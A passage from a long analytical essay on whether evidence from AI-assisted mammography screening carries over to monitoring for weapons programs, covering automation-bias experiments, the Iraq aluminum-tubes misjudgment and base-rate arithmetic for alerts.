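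The 2022 experiments tested whether presenting the boxes differently would help. Some people saw the boxes as soon as the mammogram appeared, and others searched for themselves first. Searching first led to fewer misses overall without increasing false alarms. When Kunar let people choose whether to see the boxes, they asked for them on only 34 percent of the images.

These results count against Pierson's proposal that software should search every image first. Analysts who see the marks before looking for themselves are working in the order that led to more misses. A unit could avoid this by hiding the marks at first, as the Swedish trial did, but analysts would then have to search every image, and most of the savings would disappear. Hiding the marks may not fully solve the problem either, since Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who knew that marks would follow covered less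 of the image on their first look.

Bright red boxes grab attention, and this, rather than trust, might have caused people to over-rely on them. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this by replacing the boxes with a written message beside the mammogram. In four experiments with 36 to 39 participants each, one mammogram in ten contained a cancer, and the message was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants still relied on the message too much.

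However, people missed fewer cancers when the message appeared only as a warning and was definite ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely"). If this applies to written summaries from a language model, including a line such as "no sign of undeclared activity" in every report could do more harm than leaving it out. Intelligence agencies would also have to weigh the benefit of definite warnings against their good reasons for routinely expressing uncertainty.

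The participants in these experiments were not radiologists, and a prevalence of 10 percent is far higher than in real screening. The problem may be worse when targets are rarer. Kunar describes a letter-search experiment by Drew and colleagues in which incorrect marks harmed performance more when targets were rare than when they were common.

### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

Taib, Partridge and colleagues published *Automation bias in action* in *Radiology* on July 14, 2026. They had ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 mammograms on their own. Six weeks later, the readers interpreted the same mammograms with a commercial AI system while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the system got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

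The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers fell from 71 percent (ten cancers) without the program to 39 percent (between five and six) with it. Their eyes also rested on slightly fewer places per second.

The false marks had the opposite effect. Readers working alone correctly cleared 21 percent of the 14 healthy women whom the program had wrongly marked, so these images confused people too. With the program, readers cleared 39 percent. One possible reason for the improvement is that each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such image, with marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on this image when working alone, and two did when using the program.

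Both changes amount to recalling fewer women. A general reluctance to recall anyone in the second round would produce the same pattern, and the study can't rule this out because no group read the images twice without the program. Automation bias is still the more likely explanation for a drop of 32 percentage points, especially since Kunar found the same effect in properly controlled experiments, but the exact number deserves little weight.

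Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the study also had only six healthy cases that the program correctly left unmarked, tested one company's software, and used readers with little AI experience. The program was wrong on nearly half of the cases, a higher error rate than readers would see in a clinic. If the readers noticed, they may have trusted the program less than they would in practice.

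An earlier study in the same journal also found that wrong advice from an AI system could seriously impair radiologists at every level of expertise, according to Imaging Technology News (2023).

None of this contradicts the Swedish trial, where radiologists found more cancers with software. If software marks most cancers correctly, the gain on those can easily outweigh the harm done on the few it misses. Sandia's experiments, the closest anyone has come to testing safeguards work directly, make it easier to work out how many the software has to mark before people are better off.

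### The Sandia experiments

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that the IAEA had expressed interest in using deep learning to review surveillance data and monitor open sources. The Sandia team wanted to know how such software's mistakes would affect the people using it.

Their main task came from basic research on visual search. Participants looked for a letter T with a centered crossbar among similar shapes with off-center crossbars, all in gray on a cloudy gray background. The researchers drew boxes on the images to imitate a detector, so they could set exactly how often it was right. Most participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

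Without boxes, people got 79 percent right overall, but they did better on images without a T (90 percent) than on images with one (72 percent), so even unaided they mostly erred by missing the T. Even a detector that was right only half the time improved the overall score, because a box tells people where to look. They can quickly reject a wrong box, and a right one saves them the search. Gastelum and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for reasonable accuracy and a good interface instead of holding a tool back for small improvements.

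That advice has a drawback, because people caught fewer of the detector's mistakes when it was more accurate. This was true whether the detector made both kinds of error or only one, and people also answered faster as accuracy rose. To notice a T that the detector had left unmarked, they had to search the whole image. They often missed more than half of these unmarked Ts, compared with 28 percent of all Ts when they had no detector.

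A rough calculation shows what share of targets such a detector must mark to be useful. Suppose people find 95 percent of the targets it marks, which is a guess, and 45 percent of those it leaves unmarked, which fits Sandia's description. Since people find 72 percent without the detector, it increases the total only if it marks more than 54 percent of the targets. Modern mammography software marks well over that share. A detector trained on known nuclear sites might do so for ordinary reactors but not for plants hidden inside warehouses, and its users would have no way of telling that it fell short.

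The Sandia team recommends setting detectors to mark more things, accepting more false alarms to reduce misses. In a safeguards office, an analyst who doubts a mark can ask a colleague about it, but nobody asks about something the software didn't mark. But if the software marks too much, people start to ignore it. Extra marks also take time. The British mammogram readers needed a median of 25 seconds for an image with no marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

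### Cooling towers, novices and experts

The team then tried a task closer to safeguards. Participants decided whether real photographs contained a cooling tower of the wide, curved type common at nuclear power stations. Other photographs showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam. The simulated detector was right 80 percent of the time. A few nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia did the same task as the online participants, whom the team treated as novices.

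The novices gained most when the detector correctly marked a tower. When it missed a tower or marked one that wasn't there, they did worse than they had with no detector. The experts also gained from correct answers, but wrong answers did not measurably worsen their performance.

The difference makes sense if the novices weren't sure what the towers look like. Someone who can't tell a cooling tower from a wide smokestack has little choice but to accept the detector's box. The final report by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, adds that on the hardest images, novices relied on the detector more than experts did. The team expects safeguards analysts to behave like the experts most of the time, but like novices when they have to judge unfamiliar technology, which they are likely to meet in a secret program.

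The expert group was so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate amount of harm. Targets were also much more common than they would be in real monitoring. If the 79, 90 and 72 percent scores come from the same participants, about three-fifths of the images contained a T. An analyst who looks at thousands of empty images, with a detector that is nearly always right when it flags nothing, has far more reason to stop checking, so over-reliance is probably worse in practice.

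*The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) found that the detector's help and the harm from its errors both followed different patterns in the letter search and the safeguards task. The paper recommends testing such tools in the setting where people will use them, especially when the target is ill-defined. These findings come from the same laboratory as the evidence for shared human errors, and they are a good reason not to apply numbers from one task to another.

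### Ever rarer targets

Speed and colleagues dealt with the problem of common targets, but their searchers had no software to help them. They divided people into four groups and gave each person 1,000 letter-search images over about two hours. A target appeared in 500 of the images for one group, 100 for another and 10 for a third. The fourth group saw 999 images without a target and then one with a target.

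Detection fell roughly as the researchers expected when targets became rarer. The final image, which contained a target for everyone, produced an unexpected pattern. The group with a single target most resembles weapons monitoring, but it is also the hardest to learn from, because one target is too few to calculate a person's criterion.

A follow-up study used simulated videos of intruders at a guarded site. The team wanted security professionals but could recruit only 12 general Sandia staff, and the intruders turned out to be too easy to spot. Participants still seemed more inclined to say "no threat" when threats were rare, but with so few of them, this is only weak evidence.

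### Cadets and the public

Military researchers have studied automation bias with a different task, in which people judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. After answering, most participants received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those with the most background. If AI background causes this pattern, a short introductory course could lead analysts to trust algorithms too much.

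*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

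The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been tested extensively. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to them.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent right in the practice rounds while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Still, the gap remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores. The adjustment also included AI background, which did not predict who followed wrong advice, so AI training may not be the explanation. The two surveys were also three years apart.

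The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. This figure probably means little, since the trial counts suggest it includes people who kept their answer because the advice agreed with it.

For safeguards, the bigger limitation is that the experiment tested only whether people accept wrong advice. It could not test whether they miss something when the software flags nothing, the error that hurt performance most in the mammography and Sandia experiments.

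### What changed with expertise

The low-prevalence effect appeared in students, newly trained screeners and experienced radiologists. The harm from wrong software was less uniform, as the table shows.

| Participants and task | When software missed a target | When software marked something harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, mammograms (Kunar) | Missed more | More false alarms |
| Experienced readers, mammograms (Taib and colleagues) | Missed more | Fewer false alarms |
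| Online participants, letter search (Gastelum and colleagues) | Missed more | Caught these errors more often than misses |
| Online participants, cooling towers (Gastelum and colleagues) | Did worse | Did worse |
| Nuclear experts, cooling towers (Gastelum and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change |

Expertise seems to help people reject a false mark, probably because they can examine the marked spot and identify it. It helps them less in finding something the software missed. The nuclear experts are the exception, and they may have escaped harm because the task was easy for them. A cooling tower is huge and has a distinctive shape. The cancers in the British study were much harder to see, and even without the program, the readers missed more than a quarter of the ones it had overlooked.

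If difficulty is what matters, an analyst's job title is a poor guide to how well they will cope with bad software. A reactor specialist checking a reactor site for cooling towers should do well. The same specialist would probably behave more like one of Sandia's novices when looking at a fermentation plant that might make either vaccines or a biological weapon.

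## The case that weapons programs are a different kind of problem

A tumor or a gun is a physical object, and a biopsy or a bag search can confirm whether it is there. A weapons program is a government's plan that many people carry out over years, and no single image can show it. Observers have to infer it from purchases, buildings and publications, most of which also have innocent explanations. They can identify every object correctly and still be wrong about the program. On this view, the comparison with screening fails even if analysts stay attentive and don't trust the computer too much.

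The difficulty arises because the technology is dual-use. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. A sharper photograph of the centrifuges doesn't help much, because the uncertainty is about what their owner intends to do with them.

Airports avoid this question by banning certain objects whatever their owners intend. A large kitchen knife is not allowed in the cabin, so the officer only has to find it. Some arms-control rules work the same way. Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised to declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA, so a secret enrichment plant breaks the rules even if it makes only reactor fuel. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, bases its ban on purpose. A laboratory may keep dangerous germs for vaccine research, in amounts that suit the research, but not for a weapon. The objection is therefore stronger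 for biological weapons than for undeclared nuclear plants.

Breast screening has a mild form of the same problem because it finds some tumors that would never have caused harm. A pathologist can at least confirm the tumor, and long trials can estimate how many women had treatment they didn't need.

### The differences Marrin and Clemente conceded

Marrin and Clemente likened analysts to doctors practicing preventive medicine, but they also named four differences. Doctors deal mostly with biological problems, while analysts deal mostly with what people and governments choose to do. Medicine has stronger theories of cause and effect. The people whom analysts study may be trying to deceive them. Analysts also report to policymakers, who decide what to do, whereas doctors often carry out the treatment themselves.

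They replied that each difference has a counterpart somewhere in medicine. Some patients fake illness, for instance. Other examples are psychiatrists, who diagnose conditions whose causes nobody fully understands, and radiologists, who usually report to another doctor who decides on the treatment.

This argument supports using medicine as a source of ideas for analysts, which is mainly what Marrin and Clemente wanted, but it gives less support for borrowing medicine's numbers. The counterparts to intelligence work come from all over medicine, and few come from mammography, which has some of the best measurements. A woman can't fake a clear mammogram, and her tumor doesn't change its appearance because a radiologist is looking for it. Trials like the Swedish one can be so precise partly because mammography has little in common with intelligence work.

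### Thousands of frauds, a handful of attacks

*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) makes a related argument about terrorism. Jonas was an IBM engineer, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They accepted that software can catch credit card fraud, because its designers have many thousands of known frauds to learn from every year. Major terrorist incidents happen only once or twice every few years, each planned differently, and they concluded that nobody could build a valid model from so few.

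They also rejected flagging anything unusual as a way around the shortage, because almost everyone is unusual in some respect and a terrorist can try to behave normally. They preferred to start with known suspects and follow their connections. Before September 11, 2001, the authorities suspected two of the hijackers, and the group had shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent flyer number.

Jonas and Harper's main example of failure is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, produced soon after the September 11 attacks. Asher searched records of people in America for characteristics that might suggest terrorism, including religion and ethnicity, and found 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper stressed that more than 99 percent were false positives, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

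This list is hopeless for identifying culprits but surprisingly short as a list of people to check. There were 19 hijackers among roughly 300 million people, so Asher's list had about 66,000 times as many hijackers as a random list of the same length would have on average. Because of the hindsight involved, that number is worthless as a forecast of what such software could do before an attack. But it shows that a false-positive rate means little until someone decides what will happen to the people on the list.

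A month later, Taipale replied in testimony to a Senate committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), that software can learn from activities that precede attacks instead of from the attacks themselves. These activities, such as identity theft, money transfers and the creation of front companies, happen much more often. Separate models can look for each activity, and investigators can combine the results. Specialists playing the attackers can supply more patterns.

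Taipale also wanted the software to work in stages, each examining fewer people more closely, and insisted that a flag should justify only further investigation. Early research suggested that this staged approach could work for very rare events, especially when the targets have links to one another, but Taipale acknowledged that it still needed testing in real systems.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Taipale quoted an earlier blog post in which Jonas called data mining "quite useful" for deciding which leads to pursue first when there are too many.

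### Do weapons programs have the same shortage?

Based on numbers alone, Jonas and Harper's argument should apply even more strongly to weapons programs. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. They took different routes, and the technology has changed since the first program began in the 1940s.

Physics limits a nuclear program much more than it limits a terrorist plot. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and there are only so many ways to get either. An engineer can therefore list the equipment needed without having seen a secret program, whereas the September 11 hijackers needed little more than plane tickets, knives and flying lessons. Nuclear programs also usually last for years, which gives observers many chances to notice signs of one. Taipale's reply therefore works better for nuclear weapons than it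 did for terrorism. Purchases of suitable pumps, magnets and special steels are common enough to learn from, though most of the buyers are innocent.

Chemical weapons fall in between, because certain ingredients are distinctive but much of the equipment is ordinary. The argument mostly holds for biological weapons, because a program can be small, it can use the same equipment as a vaccine maker, and there are very few past programs to study.

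General-purpose models weaken the argument further. A model trained on large collections of text and images can often recognize a new kind of object from a few examples or a written description, so nobody has to collect thousands of photographs of centrifuge parts before searching for them. Such a model may also be able to identify a part's other uses, which an ordinary object detector cannot do.

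A model that needs fewer examples for training still needs just as many for testing. If an agency has only ten known programs to test a model on and the model recognizes eight, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. The famous cases are also poor tests because the model's training data probably includes their outcomes, so a model asked today about Iraq in 2002 may repeat the answer from that data.

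### The aluminum tubes

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Most of the agencies considered Iraq's attempts to buy certain aluminum tubes "compelling evidence". A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reviewed the estimate in 2005. The Iraq chapter of the commission's report, *Case Study*, traces the nuclear misjudgment mainly to a mistake about why Iraq wanted the tubes.

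In March 2001, American agencies received reports that Iraq was looking for tubes made of a strong alloy called 7075-T6. Authorities overseas then seized a shipment on its way to Iraq, and the agencies obtained samples, so there was no doubt that the tubes existed. In screening terms, this was a hit confirmed by hand. United Nations resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so the evidence was enough to show that Iraq was trying to get a banned item.

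The agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for. The CIA thought Iraq would make them into rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside a gas centrifuge. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for an 81-millimeter artillery rocket. In April 2001 the department could not name an Iraqi weapon that matched the tubes exactly, but by May it had found one. The tubes for this rocket, which Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, had the same dimensions and alloy. The IAEA also thought rockets were the more likely use.

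The CIA gained confidence because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, considered the tubes too thick-walled and too precisely made for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, and the center did not know how precisely Iraq made it or how precisely Italy made the Medusa rocket that Iraq had copied.

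### From "could" to "would"

All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, and many analysts came to treat this as evidence that Iraq wanted them for one. But any dual-use object could serve a weapons program, so the analysts needed to compare how well the tubes suited each purpose. The tubes fitted the rocket exactly but would have made poor rotors. According to *Case Study*, Iraq's prototype centrifuge from before the 1991 Gulf War could separate four to five times as much uranium as a machine built from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make one bomb a year.

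U.S. agencies drew opposite conclusions from the enormous size of Iraq's tube order. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), the CIA inferred that Iraq was planning a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. The Energy Department calculated that the order was enough for at least 100,000 machines and pointed out that no country seeking the bomb had ever run so many. A rocket factory, however, uses tubes in bulk, and Iraq had 160,000 similar ones in stock in 1989.

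Some of the new evidence fit both explanations equally well. A CIA contractor reportedly spun one of the tubes successfully at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the joint estimate cited this as a rough sign that the tube would work as a rotor. The test was of little use by Heuer's standard, because a tube meant for a rocket would have spun just as well.

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but the CIA dismissed this as a cover story. The agency also attributed the shortage of other evidence partly to Iraq's skill at hiding it. The commission wrote that analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved." In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa rocket. The agency declined because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

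These analysts were suspicious because they had learned after the Gulf War that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought, and they did not want to be surprised again. Someone who believes that human errors carry over might call this the low-prevalence effect in reverse, in which people who expect a target demand less evidence, and that is probably part of the explanation. But that effect changes only how much evidence people require. In Iraq, expectations also changed how analysts interpreted the evidence, so that they counted a denial in favor of the accusation. The mammography experiments don't measure this change in interpretation.

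### What investigators found after the war

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, found no evidence of a centrifuge program using the tubes and concluded that rockets were the best explanation for them. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that a Senate committee concluded that prewar information had already pointed to rockets. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had said in March 2003 that there was no evidence the tubes were for anything else.

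Even then, some details did not fit. *Case Study* notes that the rocket program had long used less precise tubes, and that shortly before the war it was accepting lower-quality ones made in Iraq. The investigators wondered why it had kept trying to buy such precise tubes abroad. They blamed bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers who had tightened the specifications out of fear of their superiors. This explanation is believable, but investigators with access to factories, documents and scientists still had to infer the tubes' purpose by weighing competing explanations, including people's motives, which a pathologist examining a biopsy rarely has to consider.

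The commission's verdict also complicates the case for treating purpose as a separate kind of problem. The commission called the question of the tubes largely technical and said that the critical facts were "known or knowable," so someone could have worked out what the tubes were for. Better search tools might have helped, since a program that compared the seized tubes with Iraq's 1996 declaration could have found the match in seconds. But the rocket analysts said they had no access to the IAEA's information, and no search tool would have changed the CIA's decision not to pursue the Medusa.

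The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, because of other signs such as attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. Satellite images showed construction at one suspect site but gave little idea of its purpose. The analysts had identified several objects correctly, but most of the agencies inferred from them a program that did not exist.

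### When analysts expect nothing

Analysts can also see the signs and wrongly judge them harmless. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, a CIA analyst, describes such a case. In October 1973, the CIA's analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilizing their forces near Israel. They thought the forces were training or preparing to defend against an Israeli attack, because they assumed that neither country would start a war it was bound to lose. Their assessment that war was unlikely reached Secretary of State Henry Kissinger hours after he had learned that the war had begun.

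A supervisor later told Davis that his analysts had decided not to raise the alarm until they saw a certain sign. When it came, they waited for another, and then for a third, and by then the war had started. This looks like too strict a criterion, and it is the best support in either case for the claim that human errors carry over.

In the Sandia experiments, nuclear specialists coped better with wrong boxes than novices did. But Davis argued that specialists who know a country's normal behavior well can find it harder to accept signs of something exceptional. Before the 1973 war, the official in charge of warning was worried enough to call in the CIA's Middle East experts twice, and both times deferred to their judgment.

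Iraq and the 1973 war are famous because the analysts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often analysts misjudge purpose. But they show that experienced people can misjudge it in either direction, even with the objects in plain view.

### Finding candidates and judging purpose

People who want to model weapons monitoring on medical screening can accept all of this and still defend most of their position. They can argue that the screening evidence is about finding candidates, and that weapons monitoring also has to find candidates before anyone can debate their purpose. If software overlooks a building, or an analyst stops searching before reaching it, nobody will ask what the building is for.

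This reply depends on clear definitions of the two tasks. Finding candidates means deciding whether an object or event that fits a stated description, such as a cooling tower or an order for 7075-T6 tubes, is present. A closer look at the object itself can settle that question, at least in principle. Judging purpose means deciding whether the object belongs to a weapons program. This usually requires facts from elsewhere, such as who ordered it, what else they bought, and which other explanations fit.

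When software flags an object, the chance that it has found part of a weapons program is the product of two numbers:

*chance that the object really fits the description* × *chance that an object flagged in this way, if it does fit, belongs to a weapons program*

Suppose that 80 percent of the objects a detector flags as cooling towers are cooling towers, and that one in 500 of those towers serves a weapons program. The chance that a flag points to a weapons program is then 0.16 percent. A detector that flagged only cooling towers would raise it to just 0.2 percent. These figures are invented, but in general, identifying objects more accurately cannot raise the chance above the share of those objects that serve a weapons program. The aluminum tubes were all correctly identified as aluminum tubes, so better detection could not have prevented the mistake about their purpose.

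We can learn a good deal from screening research about finding candidates. The Missouri group's search for missile sites was this kind of task, and a site's layout largely showed its purpose. In the experiments on rare targets and misleading software, people were also looking for something with a fixed appearance.

Much less of the research helps with judging purpose. Even the written cases in the GPT-4 trial had accepted answers. Part of judging purpose could have them too, if researchers showed analysts dual-use goods whose eventual use is known and measured how well the analysts ranked the possible uses. The ground center's rocket analysts would have failed such a test on the tubes, which might have revealed what they didn't know.

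In practice, detecting objects and judging their purpose also affect each other. Once analysts decide what an object is for, they look harder for things that fit that purpose, as the agencies did when they began to notice Iraq's interest in magnets and machine tools. If software triples the number of genuine cooling towers that analysts know about, they have three times as many purposes to work out, and neither the Swedish nor the German study shows how well they would do it.

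## Unknown base rates and the value of an alert

Even if software could judge a site's purpose and flag weapons sites directly instead of cooling towers, an analyst would still want to know how likely a new alert is to be real. That depends partly on the base rate of secret weapons programs, which nobody knows.

### From accuracy to the chance that an alert is real

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how the base rate comes in. The share of alerts that are real equals the true alerts divided by all the alerts, true and false. True alerts come from real sites that the system detects, and false ones come from harmless sites that it wrongly flags. If *p* is the base rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the positive predictive value is

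*PPV* = (*Se* × *p*) ÷ [(*Se* × *p*) + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a hypothetical system checks 10,000 facilities with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. If 100 of the facilities are weapons sites, it flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless facilities, or 5 percent. So 90 of the 585 alerts are real, or about 15 percent. The table repeats the calculation for smaller numbers of real sites.

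| Real sites among 10,000 | True alerts (average) | False alerts (average) | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 500 | 0.2% |

The system is equally accurate in every row. Rarity also changes how people search, but this arithmetic would hold even for a reader whose attention never lapsed. When targets are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. With ten real sites, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent, while a specificity of 99.5 percent would raise it to 15 percent.

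The row with 50 real sites has a prevalence of 0.5 percent, close to the prevalence of cancer among women screened by mammography. Screening programs also operate with many false alarms. In the example of 10,000 mammograms, only about 3 percent of the recalled women had cancer. In the Swedish trial, the share was about a quarter, largely because specificity was higher.

A screening program can calculate its base rate from biopsies and cancer registries, and then decide whether the false alarms are worth it. An analyst looking for weapons programs has the same formula but doesn't know the base rate, and so doesn't know which row of the table applies.

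The base rate is hard to estimate from the number of alerts, which rises only from about 501 to 585 as the number of real sites goes from 1 to 100. A system with a specificity of 94.2 percent instead of 95 would also produce about 585 alerts with a single real site. Estimating the base rate this way would require knowing the specificity to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

### The share of what?

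A base rate also depends on what the analyst counts. In the search for Chinese missile sites, the same 16 known sites amounted to fewer than one per million image tiles, but about one per 130 places on the software's first list of candidates.

The base rate for weapons programs could be calculated per state, facility, shipment or image tile. North Korea has revealed two uranium enrichment plants, but they belong to one program. A buyer who splits an order into fifty deliveries creates fifty suspicious shipments, but the number of programs stays the same.

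A system's accuracy on individual facilities also doesn't carry over to whole countries. Suppose the invented system checks 100 harmless facilities in a country with no weapons program, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is more than 99 percent. If one flagged facility were enough to accuse a government, nearly every industrial country would face an accusation.

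Peters (2021) points out that there is no comprehensive list of the world's high-containment biological laboratories, where scientists handle dangerous germs, and that most states able to build such laboratories do so. Without knowing how many there are, nobody can say what share of them serve weapons programs.

### How many programs there have been

Among past weapons programs, nuclear ones are the best documented. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons program, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. The number of past programs could therefore be 31, 17 or 10, depending on what counts as a program. Even the figure of 17 is uncertain, since another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16.

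Calculating a base rate for a given year also requires knowing which programs were active then. In the codebook for their dataset, Jo and Gartzke mention Einstein's famous letter but find no concrete American nuclear activity before the government set up a research office in June 1941. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) complain that the start and completion dates of programs are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under a different coding.

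*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) scored nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966, and found that close to 80 percent were correct. The paper's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* reports that using Bleek's codings instead of another standard dataset lowered the figure to 75 percent. The disagreement over the history therefore made little difference, at least for scoring these assessments.

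Even an agreed history of weapons programs might be a poor guide to the present. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that since 1945 nuclear technology has become easier to obtain, while states have introduced treaties and inspections. Easier access should make programs more common, but treaties and inspections should make them rarer, so it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the old rate.

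The record for biological weapons is thinner. Reviews list about two dozen countries as having had a program since the early twentieth century, some of them only "possibly". Carus (2017), in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, checked the sources behind experts' lists of known and suspected programs and concluded that 18 countries never had one. If the two dozen were all on those lists too, roughly two in five of the listed countries were false alarms. This estimate is rough because a country that hid its program well could look innocent in the open literature.

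### What the United States alleges now

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, assesses that two countries, Russia and North Korea, have offensive biological weapons programs and are "in violation" of the Biological Weapons Convention. It puts China and Iran in a weaker category, "compliance concern", which means the U.S. government has reason to believe a state may have broken its obligations but has not determined that it did, because the facts or the law are uncertain.

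The wording on Iran shows how uncertain assessments in this category can be. The State Department assesses that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes. But it doesn't know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open, and it has trouble distinguishing some permitted Iranian work from prohibited work. It also says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated a program that it assesses ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s.

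None of these findings comes with a probability. "Assesses" could mean 70 percent or 99 percent, so anyone turning the findings into a base rate would have to guess. The public count may also be too low, because the department puts some findings only in secret annexes.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation names seven countries still suspected of having offensive biological programs, adding Egypt, Israel and Syria to the State Department's four. The lists differ partly because the department judges countries against their treaty obligations, and Israel is not a member of the convention. If the invented system checked whole states with the same accuracy, about 16 percent of its alerts would be real if two of the convention's 186 members had programs, and about 40 percent if seven of some 195 states did. Both counts are of suspected programs, so an agency that used them to judge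 new alerts would partly be relying on its own earlier conclusions.

For chemical weapons, the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) certifies that Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria were not complying in 2023, and says the United States cannot certify China's compliance. This is not a list of active programs, since the finding on Burma concerns an undeclared program from the 1980s and an old factory that it never destroyed. North Korea is missing because it never joined the treaty, although the department mentions in its other report that North Korea has used chemical weapons.

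Allegations also change over time. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* says that the United States accused China in 2003 of having an advanced chemical weapons research program, and that such allegations have since become milder. China may have reduced its activity, or the United States may have changed its view of what China had been doing.

### A low rate that someone can estimate

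Terrorism researchers face the same problem but have better estimates of the base rate. In *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (2021), Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, estimates that about three new global neojihadis emerge per 100 million people a year in Western countries. He uses the term for people who commit violence for a worldwide jihad. He argues that with a rate that low, any indicator that isn't perfectly specific will produce many false positives. Most of them will be people who openly sympathize with the cause but never turn to violence. Pursuing them diverts resources from real threats and leads to unfair harassment and even prosecution.

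The Intercept (2017) describes a hypothetical example from a book, in which police forces across the West apply a profile to 25 million Muslims. The profile catches all 22 terrorists who emerge that year but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, so the police also jail 250,000 innocent people. About one arrest in 11,000 is correct. For half the arrests to be correct, the profile would have to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent person in a million.

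The example also shows that narrowing the population can help very little. Those 22 people amount to a rate of about 88 per 100 million in the group under suspicion, roughly thirty times Sageman's rate for the whole population, yet the dragnet is still indefensible.

Sageman can reject the profile because he can estimate the base rate. Terrorists usually become known through attacks and trials, so someone can count them, at least roughly. A secret weapons program may stay hidden for decades, leaving nothing to count. Without a base rate, no one can use this argument to show that nearly all alerts about weapons sites are false, or that a useful share are real.

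A long run of false alarms is also harder to interpret when looking for weapons programs than in mammography. It could mean that the software is bad or that there was nothing to find. A clinic could tell which by checking how the software does on known cancers.

### Looking only at suspects

Analysts usually start with countries and places that already look suspicious and rarely check facilities at random, so the base rate among the facilities they check should be higher. The best evidence for this comes from the assessments of 1957 to 1966.

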